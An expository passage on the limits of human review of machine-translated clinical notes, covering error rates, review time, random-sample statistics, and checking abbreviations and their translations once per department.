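Human review does not guarantee an accurate translation. In Martos and colleagues' study, professional translators working from scratch made clinically impactful errors in 7% to 20% of sections, depending on the language. Ward shorthand would be harder for them, since they may never have seen a particular intensive care unit's abbreviations. In the psychiatric study, two reviewers with clinical experience approved the unchanged "n3" that later became three doses a day.

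Time is the other constraint. The regulation requires language help to be timely as well as accurate. According to Martos and colleagues, hospitals can get a written translation within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases, but it more often takes several days, by which time the patient has gone home. Reviewing a machine draft should be faster than translating from scratch, but it is still too slow for a large archive. At five minutes a note, 100,000 notes would take over 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work.

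Reviewers can check a random sample instead. If they find no harmful errors in 300 notes, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing none would be $0.99^{300}$, about 5%. But a random sample is a poor way to find errors in rare terms. If a term appears in one note in 1,000, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing it.

Translation software tends to repeat its mistakes, so reviewers can use their time better by checking each abbreviation and specialist term, and its translation, once for each department. In the Austrian discharge summaries, 100 documents contained 750 different abbreviations, which a bilingual clinician could check in a few days. Each entry should include a line or two of context, since a list showing only "HT" and "hypertension" would look correct even where "HT" meant something else.
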